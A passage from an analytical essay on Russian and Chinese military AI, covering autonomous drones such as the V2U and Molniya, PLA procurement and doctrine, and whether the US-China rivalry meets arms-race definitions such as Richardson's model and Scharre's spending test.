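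The evidence for swarming is weaker. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven, and Bondar suggests, as an inference, that they recognise one another by the markings painted on their wings. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together, which she treats as a group decision by the machines. But V2Us recovered in June and July still had modems, so a person could have redirected the group in May.

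The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* is more sceptical about both armies. It argues that drones with machine learning still need people to identify targets or retrain the model for new conditions, and generally need some communication with an operator. The later V2Us appear not to need that communication, but they still seem to depend on people for training, because someone has to decide in advance what the software should look for.

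### Shaheds with cameras and processors

In June 2025 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, published photographs of a Shahed-136 with a camera and an AI module. Ukrainian military intelligence then examined a drone from the new "MS series" that Ukrainian forces had shot down in the Sumy region. It contained an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin (Khrystoforov, 2025, *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI*).

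Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that a Ukrainian general, Vladyslav Klochkov, called the new Shahed a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target without outside commands. *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, more cautiously describes the hardware as "believed to enable" target recognition and terminal guidance.

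The evidence better supports a cautious reading of Russia's progress on AI weapons. *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone* (Litnarovych, 2025) reports that Beskrestnov's Shahed also had a radio control system, so someone in Russia may have been watching the video and steering. It is also uncertain whether Russia developed the upgrade. Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence judged the MS-series drone to be Iranian-made, with changes that might point to joint work. When the agency found a Jetson Orin in Russia's S-71 cruise missile in August 2026, it wrote only that the part "may indicate" AI, according to *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (Levytska, 2026).

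### The Molniya attack in Zaporizhzhia

The best evidence that a Russian drone chose its own target concerns the Molniya, which is much cheaper than the Lancet. Volunteers first built it in garages from foam, plywood and commercial parts, for about $300. Reports of its use at the front began in May 2024, and the state then paid for mass production. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the second model and 400 Lancets, which cost around $50,000 each. The standard Molniya has simple terminal guidance.

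In May 2026 Russia apparently began testing more autonomous Molniya drones. On 6 July one exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, operators sent the drone to the station, and its software chose the exact target on arrival. The software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building to reach them.

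Ukrainian investigators noticed that these drones had no antennas for remote control, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* rightly points out that a drone on a programmed route would also lack them. Investigators found stronger evidence on the drones' unencrypted Jetson Orin modules, which contained pictures of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own.

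Some uncertainty remains because the investigators were Ukrainian and the accounts differ on where the modules came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentions modules from both this attack and intact test drones, while The Insider refers to the wreckage of other drones. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, though in Rzeczpospolita's account the claim holds only if the findings are confirmed.

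The planners chose the petrol station but specified only a class of object to target there, leaving the weapon to choose which one. Under the test that the chair of the UN talks described, this counts as the weapon selecting its target. The software was quite limited, however. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described it as a pre-programmed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track particular objects.

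Ukraine probably used such a weapon before Russia did. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had recently tested a fully autonomous system against targets in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

### Computing power, people and models

Russia is weakest in AI research. Sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips, although some arrive through third countries. CSIS cites reports that Indian firms shipped servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. At around $30,000 per chip, that would be roughly 10,000 chips, which is large relative to Russia's 2030 goal but small by the standards of the leading American companies.

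The war also drove skilled people abroad. Chernyshova (2024), reporting for the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, described Russia's worst labour shortage in decades, with the biggest brain drain in software development. In November 2023 The Express Tribune put Russia in a second tier of AI research, far behind the United States and China, and noted that sanctions had cut cooperation with Western researchers. Training 15,500 specialists a year would help, but new graduates cannot quickly replace experienced researchers. Putin counters that Russian scientists are among the most cited in the field. That may be true of some individuals, but it does not make up for those who left.

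In *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*, the pro-government news agency Regnum counts Russia among the few countries with their own AI models and says Russia exports them. Sberbank has GigaChat and Yandex has Alice AI, but Bondar finds that Russian developers generally build on foreign open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They use Llama and Mistral from the West, and Qwen and DeepSeek from China.

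Both accounts can be true, since a country can train a few models and still use better foreign ones for most practical work. Using open-weight models also carries less risk than Putin's "button" suggests, because a foreign company cannot switch off a model that Russians have already downloaded. It can, however, stop publishing newer ones.

### American chips and Chinese parts

Bondar examined 705 AI-related components from Russian drones in a Ukrainian military intelligence database. American companies made about 69% of the memory units, 57% of the processors and 38% of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9% of the total.

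Bondar's figures can fit the usual picture of Russian drones full of Chinese parts because they classify components by where the manufacturer is headquartered and leave out ordinary parts such as motors. In the V2U, the motor, satellite-navigation unit, servos and power electronics are Chinese, and the AI computer is American. The figures also don't show who sold the parts to Russia. The Insider reports that, according to Ukrainian authorities, about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China, so a part counted as American may have come by that route.

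Russia depends on the Jetson Orin, but so far this hasn't stopped it. The cheapest version costs $249, and resellers offer used ones. Adding one to a $300 Molniya nearly doubles the drone's price, which gives Russia a reason to keep most Molniyas on simpler software even if it can get all the modules it wants.

### What Russia does well

The war gives Russian developers footage of real targets and quick feedback on what failed, neither of which they could buy. ZALA says it retrained the Lancet's neural networks on larger and better data. If the Lancet can aim at weak points on many kinds of Western vehicle, as the company implies, ZALA must have a large collection of such footage. Its civilian customers provide further data and income.

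Feedback is also fast. The Molniya went from its first reported use to thousands of launches a month in about 16 months, and all mass-produced versions now have basic AI. Defence minister Belousov has said that he is satisfied with "garage-level development and assembly". The state leaves volunteers to pay for early failures and funds mass production once a design has worked in battle.

Russia can also build drones in large numbers. A draft aviation strategy sets a target of around 130,000 larger drones a year by 2030. American officials told The New York Times that Russia was thought to be ahead of the United States in building factories for advanced drones. Russia learned to make Shahed drones from Iran, but in 2026 Iran used Russian-made copies against the United Arab Emirates, according to reports that Bondar cites.

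### Leader or skilled user?

The strongest evidence that Russia is still competing for leadership in AI is its weapons. Bondar calls the V2U "a qualitatively new class of battlefield threat", and Russia has probably used autonomous targeting in combat before most richer countries. Putin still wants Russia to be at the forefront, and has put the defence minister on a commission that oversees computing, energy and domestic language models. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, compares the military effect of AI to that of electricity, computers or the aeroplane. If he is right, an army could gain a great deal by making good use of AI that others invented.

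Bondar also makes the stronger case that Russia has become skilled at using other countries' technology. She writes that Russia "is not competing with major powers in the race for frontier AI" and is adapting existing models to practical tasks. The V2U supports this view, since it combines an American computer, Chinese parts and a program based on open-source software. Kushnikov's description of the Zaporizhzhia software also supports it.

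Russia lacks the computing power and money to compete for AI leadership in the sense of Putin's 2017 remark, and Putin himself now rejects the remark's premise. But Russia is among the world's most experienced countries at putting simple AI into cheap weapons. Ukraine can buy the same modules and download the same models, so any lasting Russian advantage would have to come from building more drones and training crews faster.

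## How far AI has entered China's armed forces, 2019–2026

China has much of what Russia lacks for military AI, including large technology companies, its own language models and the factories that make most drone parts. But the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has not fought a war in more than four decades, so outsiders have no wreckage to examine and rely mostly on speeches, military journals, procurement notices and displays. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, because there is no systematic and reliable access to the information.

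### The official line after 2019

In its 2019 white paper, the Chinese government said intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". A year later Xi Jinping, who chairs the Central Military Commission, named intelligentization as the third step towards a world-class military by mid-century, after mechanization and informationization. The 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021 directed the armed forces to "accelerate integrated development" of all three (Bresnick, 2024, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*). The PLA therefore had to work on AI without waiting to finish connecting its weapons and sensors.

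At the party congress of October 2022, Xi called for faster development of uncrewed and intelligent combat capabilities. In March 2025, he told military delegates to the national legislature to speed up "new quality combat power". A general in the Central Theater Command said this meant using China's economic growth to strengthen research in fields such as AI and big data. In October 2025, the party's Central Committee repeated the phrase about integrated development in its aims for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

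These statements contain no measurable AI goal for the PLA. Bresnick says the PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and he thinks the vagueness is deliberate.

The government's economic goals are much more precise. In its "AI Plus" directive of August 2025, the State Council set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The directive covers science, industry, consumption and public services, so these percentages do not measure the PLA's progress. Civilian adoption may still help the armed forces indirectly. For example, Chinese factories already use AI to manage stock, and a military warehouse could use much the same software.

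### What the PLA wants AI for

According to the Pentagon, the PLA's core operational concept is to use AI to find weak points in an opponent's network of sensors, communications and command posts, and then strike them. This helps explain why Chinese officers write so much about the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to checking whether a strike destroyed it.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. In one, two members of an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, describe a method they call order dispatch. Commanders would publish a live list of targets instead of matching weapons to targets in advance. Software would estimate how much damage each available weapon could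 do and assign the job, much as a taxi app picks a driver. The software would then close the kill chain "autonomously". The passage does not make clear whether a human would approve each strike.

Wang and colleagues doubt that AI can speed up every step equally. Existing software is well suited to finding and classifying possible targets. Tactical decisions are harder because they require a model of the physical world, cause and effect, and which risks are worth taking. Wang and colleagues think the systems of late 2025 lacked such a model. If they are right, the PLA could get much faster at spotting ships but not much faster at deciding how to respond.

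Chinese researchers nonetheless see command as the next stage after putting AI in weapons. Nouwens describes their long-term goal as a "command brain", though she considers it far off. Simulation would come first, because it could train officers who have never been in combat and produce data for the command software.

AI appeals to Chinese leaders partly because they do not trust their officers' judgement. The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for officers who struggle to assess a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make their own decisions, deploy forces and handle surprises. Another remedy would be mission command, in which superiors set the aim and leave the method to subordinates, but this is hard to reconcile with the party's centralised control of the army. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command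 Could Affect a Future...*, see a fundamental tension here, because the PLA expects future wars to place growing demands on human decision-makers.

Software that recommends decisions might help weak officers without giving them more freedom, but an officer who cannot assess a situation would also struggle to notice when the software is wrong. Nouwens suggests that leaders could also want such software as a safeguard against disloyalty if corruption among senior officers continues.

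The PLA also wants AI to combine data from different sensors, a task known as data fusion. Several weak signals, such as a radar return and a blurred satellite picture, may together identify a ship when one alone would not. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) found many requests for software to track ships and recognise submarines by sonar. It links these requests to American submarines, which tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan. Other requests were for software to translate Ukrainian documents, forecast social unrest from news and social media, and generate fake videos from a library of samples in at least ten languages.

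Chinese military writers make their most ambitious predictions about uncrewed aircraft and swarms. In a Chinese military text reported on by The Washington Times (2026), Chai Shan argues that air combat will inevitably become intelligentized, with uncrewed systems in the lead and AI managing them. Major General Zeng Haiqing writes of cheap uncrewed vehicles that divide tasks among themselves and attack in numbers too large for the defences. Chinese engineers have published on most of the smaller problems this involves, such as avoiding collisions, keeping formation and deciding which drone attacks which target.

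In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology had tested drone-swarm software on real aircraft. It said one operator could control more than 200 drones, which flew in precise formations and divided reconnaissance tasks among themselves. The formations are weak evidence of military use, since civilian light shows fly thousands of drones in formation along planned routes. Dividing tasks during the flight is more impressive, but the report does not show that the drones could do this under jamming.

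Wang and colleagues found several reports of units using AI in logistics. Units of the army, navy and air force say they use it to manage warehouses. Researchers also want to use it to predict how much fuel aircraft will need and when equipment will fail. One article proposes humanoid robots that carry 3D printers and make spare parts on the battlefield. The article lists energy supply, motion control and unreliable algorithms as remaining obstacles. For faster decisions and cooperation between machines, Wang and colleagues found conceptual discussion in PLA publications but no concrete applications.

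### What procurement notices show

Procurement notices are the best public evidence of how far the PLA has adopted AI because they show what its units asked for and, in many cases, what they paid. In 2021 CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* analysed 343 contracts for AI-related equipment from a sample of more than 66,000 procurement records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024.

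The researchers used different samples and methods, so these two totals do not show that purchases grew eightfold. In the newer data, the PLA published 1,039 award notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is an increase of 20%, though McFaul and colleagues give it as 16%. The value of the contracts rose by 12.5%.

The 2,090 notices that include a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 per contract. These contracts make up less than 0.1% of China's military spending, which amounts to several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA's spending on AI must be higher because the data exclude classified contracts, and software inside a missile or a fighter jet may never have its own notice. But McFaul and colleagues define AI broadly enough to include virtual reality, smart manufacturing and data collection, so some of the contracts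 have little to do with fighting.

Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of the process, examining more than 9,000 requests for bids from 2023 and 2024 and reading a large subset by hand. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for algorithms to calculate satellites' orbits, which would help in tracking the satellites and perhaps in attacking them. Budgets were mostly small and deadlines short, often three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapon.

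The requests are good evidence of what the PLA wants, but less so of what it has. Probasco and colleagues could not tell whether the resulting systems worked or whether any unit adopted them. They take the small budgets and short deadlines as signs of experimentation, which seems right, and experiments often fail. Other researchers would find the quotations hard to check, because the requests are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not cite them individually.

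### Military-civil fusion in practice

In 2017 the State Council wanted civilian companies and universities to do more defence work. The award notices are a way to check whether they have. McFaul and colleagues divided the 338 organisations that won at least two AI-related contracts into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

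| Type of supplier | Total value of contracts, 2023–2024 | Average contract |
|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 |

Nontraditional vendors, which are civilian companies, made up 243 of the 338 organisations and won 764 PLA contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010. But state-owned enterprises received more than 60% of the money, and their average contract was over four times as large.

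Well-known institutions won the most contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92, and the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90. Seven universities with close ties to the arms industry, known as the Seven Sons of National Defense, won 114 between them. Northwestern Polytechnical University, the most successful of the seven, received almost $700,000 to design and test one algorithm.

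Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won as many as 20 contracts. Its projects included speech translation and decision support. It is not a clear example of a civilian newcomer, because until 2021 it belonged to iFlytek, a speech-recognition company that has worked on state surveillance, and its new owners included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

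McFaul and colleagues also found that nontraditional vendors won 61% of the contracts they bid for, about the same as research institutions (61%) and state-owned enterprises (63%). They think this challenges the view that state-owned companies face little competition. However, the figures cover only organisations that had won at least two contracts. They leave out the 2,229 of 3,789 bidders that won nothing, whose records would show any barriers to newcomers. The notices also name only the three most competitive bidders for each contract, which makes everyone's success rate look higher than it was.

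Other evidence also suggests that the policy falls short. Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest start-ups. Bresnick cites Chinese experts who complain that the PLA keeps poor track of its data and does not let suppliers see it. A company may therefore win a contract for target-recognition software but lack the images to train it. Ukraine's Defence Ministry, by contrast, lets vetted companies train their models on its battlefield footage.

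It is also hard to say how much of the change the policy of "military-civil fusion" caused. A military that wants speech recognition or image analysis would probably buy from the companies that are good at it even without the policy. Chinese officials have used the term less often in public in recent years, although the goals seem unchanged.

### DeepSeek and other open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for language models that perform well and cost little to run. The models are open-weight, so PLA units and their suppliers can adapt them and run them on their own computers without sending secrets to an outside company.

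Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that the PLA issued dozens of procurement notices specifically for tools based on DeepSeek in the six months to October 2025. Private companies won most of these contracts. The notices are a tiny share of those on the procurement platform, which publishes around 25,000 a day, but they show that PLA units were paying for the technology.

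Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company from a coal-mining region, was one of the larger winners of PLA contracts. It sells computers based mainly on Huawei processors. The Jamestown Foundation takes its contracts as a sign that the traditional arms suppliers cannot meet the PLA's demand for Chinese AI hardware. That is possible, but one company's success is weak evidence for it. Domestic hardware matters to the PLA because American export controls limit China's access to the most advanced chips.

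The claims about what DeepSeek can do in war are less well supported. An article from the National University of Defense Technology says that training DeepSeek takes about 40% less energy than training models of GPT-4's class. Another Chinese article says it is one-eighth the size of GPT-4 and concludes that it could run on drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or training energy, so both comparisons rest on estimates.

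Researchers at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy are more sceptical. They consider R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, too large for small autonomous weapons and recommend V3 as more compact, though they warn that it reasons less deeply. But both models have 671 billion parameters, too many to fit on a small drone. The researchers may have meant the much smaller models that DeepSeek also offers.

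V3 also sometimes produces what Chinese evaluators call unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other analysts worry that an enemy could study an openly published model and learn to manipulate it. The safer uses are in offices and laboratories. A senior engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters has said his team uses DeepSeek in its aircraft research. This is believable and fairly ordinary, since engineers in many countries use language models.

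### Arms fairs and the parade of September 2025

Arms fairs are weaker evidence than contracts because manufacturers go there to attract buyers. At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, the Chinese aircraft industry displayed the Jiu Tian, a large drone advertised as able to release a swarm of smaller ones. The drone did not fly until December 2025.

On 3 September 2025 the PLA held a large parade in Beijing. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the equipment on display included uncrewed ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. In August the defence ministry, Xinhua and People's Daily had all run headlines about how intelligentized the forces in the parade would be.

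People's Daily mentioned three kinds of intelligentization: uncrewed combat systems, simulations to rehearse the parade, and AI to register and monitor the equipment. These details were more modest than the headlines. The last two are sensible uses of software but hardly amount to a new form of war.

A parade can prove that equipment exists, at least as a few prototypes or mock-ups, and that the government wants people to see it. The organisers gave uncrewed systems a prominent place, which also indicates something about priorities. But a parade doesn't show how many of these systems the PLA has, whether ordinary units train with them, whether they would work under jamming or how autonomous they are. Film of a GJ-11 drone and a piloted J-20 fighter is better evidence because it shows them flying together, but it doesn't show who or what is steering the drone.

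The PLA's reorganisation is probably better evidence of its intentions than the parade. In April 2024 it dissolved its Strategic Support Force and created, among other branches, an Information Support Force to build and run its networks. In June 2025 a communications college became that force's own university, with a higher military rank and ten degree subjects, including big data and intelligent vision. These changes move officers, budgets and careers, so they are harder to make for show. They also suggest that the PLA still regards its networks as unfinished, six years after the white paper described them that way.

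### The obstacles that Chinese experts name

Bresnick instead looked at what Chinese experts think is going wrong. He searched a Chinese academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022, found 130 relevant to military AI, and studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. People affiliated with the PLA wrote 20 of the 59, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and people at civilian universities wrote 12. The rest had other or unknown authors. The study therefore covers defence experts in general more than serving officers.

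Many of these experts worried about the PLA's data. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the PLA still recorded some of its data on paper and seldom digitised it. Others pointed out that China has no recent combat data, and that exercises lack the scale and intensity of a real war. A model trained on exercises may fail when an enemy behaves differently. Even data from real battles would not fully solve this, because it can be hard to label sensor readings correctly in the confusion. The experts' proposed remedies include simulated data, methods that learn from small samples, and buying help from commercial firms.

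Data networks were another weak point. Drones produce more video than military radio links can transmit, and parts of the PLA depend on links that are expensive and fragile. Information often stays on the aircraft or ship that collected it. Long-range communication underwater is close to impossible. Some authors want better networks, while others want more autonomous machines that need to communicate less. Jamming also pushed Ukraine and Russia towards more autonomy.

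The experts also distrusted the software. They wrote that nobody can fully explain why a neural network gives a particular answer, that altered data can fool it, and that it cannot reliably tell soldiers from civilians. They complained that the PLA lacked common testing standards and that no test can cover every situation in a war. A drone that passes a test on its own may behave differently in a swarm. American officers have raised many of the same concerns about their own systems.

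Most of these experts believed that the United States was ahead in military AI. One article from a laboratory at Tsinghua University described Chinese military intelligentization as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration. American officials, however, often say that China is catching up or already leads. People on both sides have a reason to emphasise their own country's weaknesses, because it can bring in research money.

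Bresnick's method may also overstate the problems somewhat. He counts an expert's recommendation to develop a technology as evidence that the PLA is weak in it, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career and experts may therefore express it indirectly. That is plausible, but researchers also recommend more work on technologies that already work well. Censorship may have the opposite effect and hide some problems, since the harshest articles may have been removed.

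His articles are several years old, and AI has changed a great deal since 2022. Wang and colleagues provide the best update. PLA authors writing in 2024 and 2025 still complained about scarce data, especially for underwater operations and air combat, and were still trying to solve the problem of slow or interrupted communications. Language models have added new worries, such as convincing but false answers. Some authors also warn of "information cocoons", where commanders see only what the software selects. One article says AI will change the nature of the fog of war instead of removing it.

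Bresnick left personnel out of his study, but newer literature covers the subject. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that the quality of the users will decide whether intelligentized operations succeed, because software cannot take responsibility for what it recommends. Proposed solutions include standard AI courses, a library of teaching cases, and temporary work for PLA personnel on large civilian construction projects that use AI, to gain practical experience. Nouwens also lists a lack of talent among the main obstacles to AI in command.

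The two studies differ on escalation, the danger that a limited clash becomes a larger war. Most of the authors Bresnick cites feared that military AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and arms races and make escalation harder to control. Wang and colleagues found relatively little about escalation in the later PLA literature and call this omission a possible blind spot.

The two samples are too different to show that the PLA has stopped worrying. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", so he was bound to find many articles about the risk of war. Wang and colleagues read mostly engineering journals, which are likely to say more about radar and drone formations. They also suggest that the PLA may keep discussions of the risk of war in classified journals or leave them to civilian experts. The subject still appears in open PLA writing. In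 2024 researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons could make it easier to start a military intervention, although they were referring to an unnamed "hegemonic" country, presumably the United States.

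## Whether the rivals are racing one another, 2018–2026

In 2018 Michael Griffin, a Pentagon under secretary who wanted the United States to spend more on AI, said, "There might be an artificial intelligence arms race, but we're not yet in it." By April 2026 the New York Times reporters Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian were describing "an escalating global arms race" in autonomous weapons (*US, China race to build AI weapons*). A race may have begun in between, or people may just have become readier to use the phrase. China and Russia have both put AI into their armed forces, but they are in an arms race with the United States only if each side is arming because of the other.

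### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who made major contributions to the mathematics of weather. While serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War, he began to write the causes of war as equations. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes the best-known pair, which covers two hostile countries with arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

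dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is how fast the first country's arms are growing. The term ky is its reaction to its rival, and the larger k is, the more it builds for each weapon the rival has. The term −ax is how much its own arms slow that growth, since every weapon takes money and effort to keep. Richardson called g the grievance. It covers every reason to arm that does not depend on how well armed the rival is, and it is negative if the country is content. The second equation works the same way for the other country, with l, b and h in place of k, a and g.

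The two countries are in balance when neither is adding or scrapping weapons. The balance is stable if the product of the two drags, ab, is greater than the product of the two reactions, kl. If ab < kl, two countries with grievances keep building without limit.

Suppose that a = b = 0.5 and g = h = 2. If k = l = 0.3, then ab is 0.25 and kl is only 0.09, and each country settles at (0.5 × 2 + 0.3 × 2) / (0.25 − 0.09) = 10. If k = l = 0.6, then kl is 0.36 and they never settle. If both start with no arms at all, each country's arms grow like this:

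| Years | k = l = 0.3 | k = l = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3 | 13 |
| 10 | 8.6 | 34 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 128 |
| 30 | 10.0 | 382 |

If neither country reacted to the other, each would still build up to 4 because of its grievance. So in the calmer case, each country builds 6 of its 10 units only in response to its rival, even though the build-up eventually stops. Evidence that one government reacted to another is therefore not enough to show a runaway race. A runaway race also requires both countries to react, because if the second ignores the first, l and kl are both zero and the build-up always levels off.

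Richardson tested the model on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, reproduces the figures. The four budgets together rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, and the yearly increase grew from 3% to 21%. Richardson estimated that k exceeded a by about 0.73, far into the unstable range. He was delighted with the fit, but a straight line through four points is a weak test of the model.

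Smith explains that such tests rarely settle anything because military spending can also grow fast when a country has its own arms industry to support, or when two countries are both arming against a third, and the figures may look the same in each case. He finds limited evidence for stable equations of this type. They fit India and Pakistan better than most cases between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Nobody could fit the equations to military AI, because there is no agreed measure for x, but they are still useful for sorting the evidence into reaction, drag and everything else.

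### Scharre's spending test

Paul Scharre of CNAS argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He took the definition from a 1979 article by Michael Wallace, who required "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth had to come from military competition rather than domestic politics. The countries also had to be roughly comparable in strength, with defence policies that depended heavily on each other.

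Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%. Spending growth in Richardson's four countries passed 10% in 1912, though his figures are not adjusted for inflation.

Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the other conditions for an arms race, but not the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion. Companies were spending far more, but mostly not on weapons. Scharre also argued that AI is more like electricity than a missile, so a country can adopt it widely without buying arms. He thought "security dilemma" described the situation better.

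One problem with the test is that it compares a share, 0.7%, with Wallace's threshold for growth. A small programme can still double every year. Scharre could reply that Wallace meant growth in the whole military budget, which such a small item cannot move far from its usual rate. That is true, but by that standard rivals could never have an arms race in anything cheap. A module costing $100 or less can give an ordinary FPV drone terminal guidance, so two armies could compete hard over such software without much effect on their budgets.

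Other researchers have disagreed with Scharre more about the label than the facts. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, agree that this is not a classic arms race, but see clear competition over AI and a persistent narrative of a race. *Arms Race or Innovation Race*, from the German research group PEASEC, describes a middle ground in which governments have a mix of security, economic and status motives and rarely use their opportunities to cooperate. Eslami, Vieira and colleagues, in *The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races*, treat such races as real. Their subject includes command systems, supply chains and technological sovereignty, and anyone who counts all of these as armament will see an arms race where Scharre does not.

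### The test with newer budgets

Frenkel and her colleagues reported in April 2026 that the Pentagon had requested more than $13 billion for autonomous systems in its latest budget. That is a little over 1% of the whole defence budget, which is now around $1 trillion. Scharre gave a similar figure for AI in an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Spending as a share of the budget has hardly changed since 2020. Scharre called the contest an "adoption competition", meaning that the military that learns to use the technology best will win.

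Going from $5 billion to $13 billion, however, takes an increase of roughly 15% a year, which is above Wallace's threshold even after allowing for some inflation. But the $5 billion is for AI research, while the $13 billion is for autonomous systems, and much of the cost of an autonomous aircraft is the aircraft itself. The $13 billion is also a budget request, not money already spent.

Wallace measured total military spending. China's official defence budget has been growing by about 7% a year, faster than Wallace's normal rate but short of an arms race. In the United States, the White House asked for a 13% increase for fiscal 2026, and in January 2026 President Trump called for a budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, an increase of about half. If Congress agreed to anything close to that, the United States would easily pass Wallace's threshold for an arms race. But Wallace required two countries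 to pass it at the same time, and AI is a small part of either country's total.

World military spending reached $2.88 trillion in 2025, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. That figure is weak evidence of a race between the United States and China, because it includes spending by Russia and Ukraine, which are at war, and by European countries that are rearming partly since they doubt American support for NATO.

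The data for this test are also incomplete. American spending on AI is spread over many programmes, and much of China's is secret. Some researchers told the New York Times that China spends about as much as the United States. The PLA's published AI contracts are too small a part of its spending to settle the matter. The available figures do not show an arms race in Wallace's sense, but they are too incomplete to rule out rapid growth in military AI on both sides.

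### American programmes as possible reactions

Budgets show how much a country is buying but not why. To learn why, it helps to check, for individual programmes, whether a rival's move came first, whether officials gave that move as their reason, and whether the country would probably have gone ahead anyway.

Project Maven began in 2017 because the American military was collecting more drone footage, satellite pictures and intercepted signals than its analysts could go through. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who helped create the project, told the New York Times, in the longer version carried by The Indian Express, that nothing in the military's own laboratories could have produced results in less than a couple of years. Rivalry was in the background, since the Pentagon had justified the Third Offset by pointing to China and Russia. But the military would have wanted such software anyway,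 given how much footage it had. The project also moved slowly for a project in a race. Google withdrew after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over in 2019.

Replicator was much more openly about China. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said they would help to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. She was reacting to a rival, but to the size of its conventional forces more than to its AI. Richardson's model allows for this, since x and y can be different kinds of weapon. Her announcement is still evidence against the idea that the two countries are matching each other's algorithms.

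In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every branch of the armed forces to adopt AI and told them to "accelerate like hell". *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes him as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins". Hegseth clearly wanted the services to act as if they were in a race. His words are weaker evidence that a particular Chinese programme prompted the order, because a secretary trying to hurry a slow bureaucracy would find talk of a race useful anyway.

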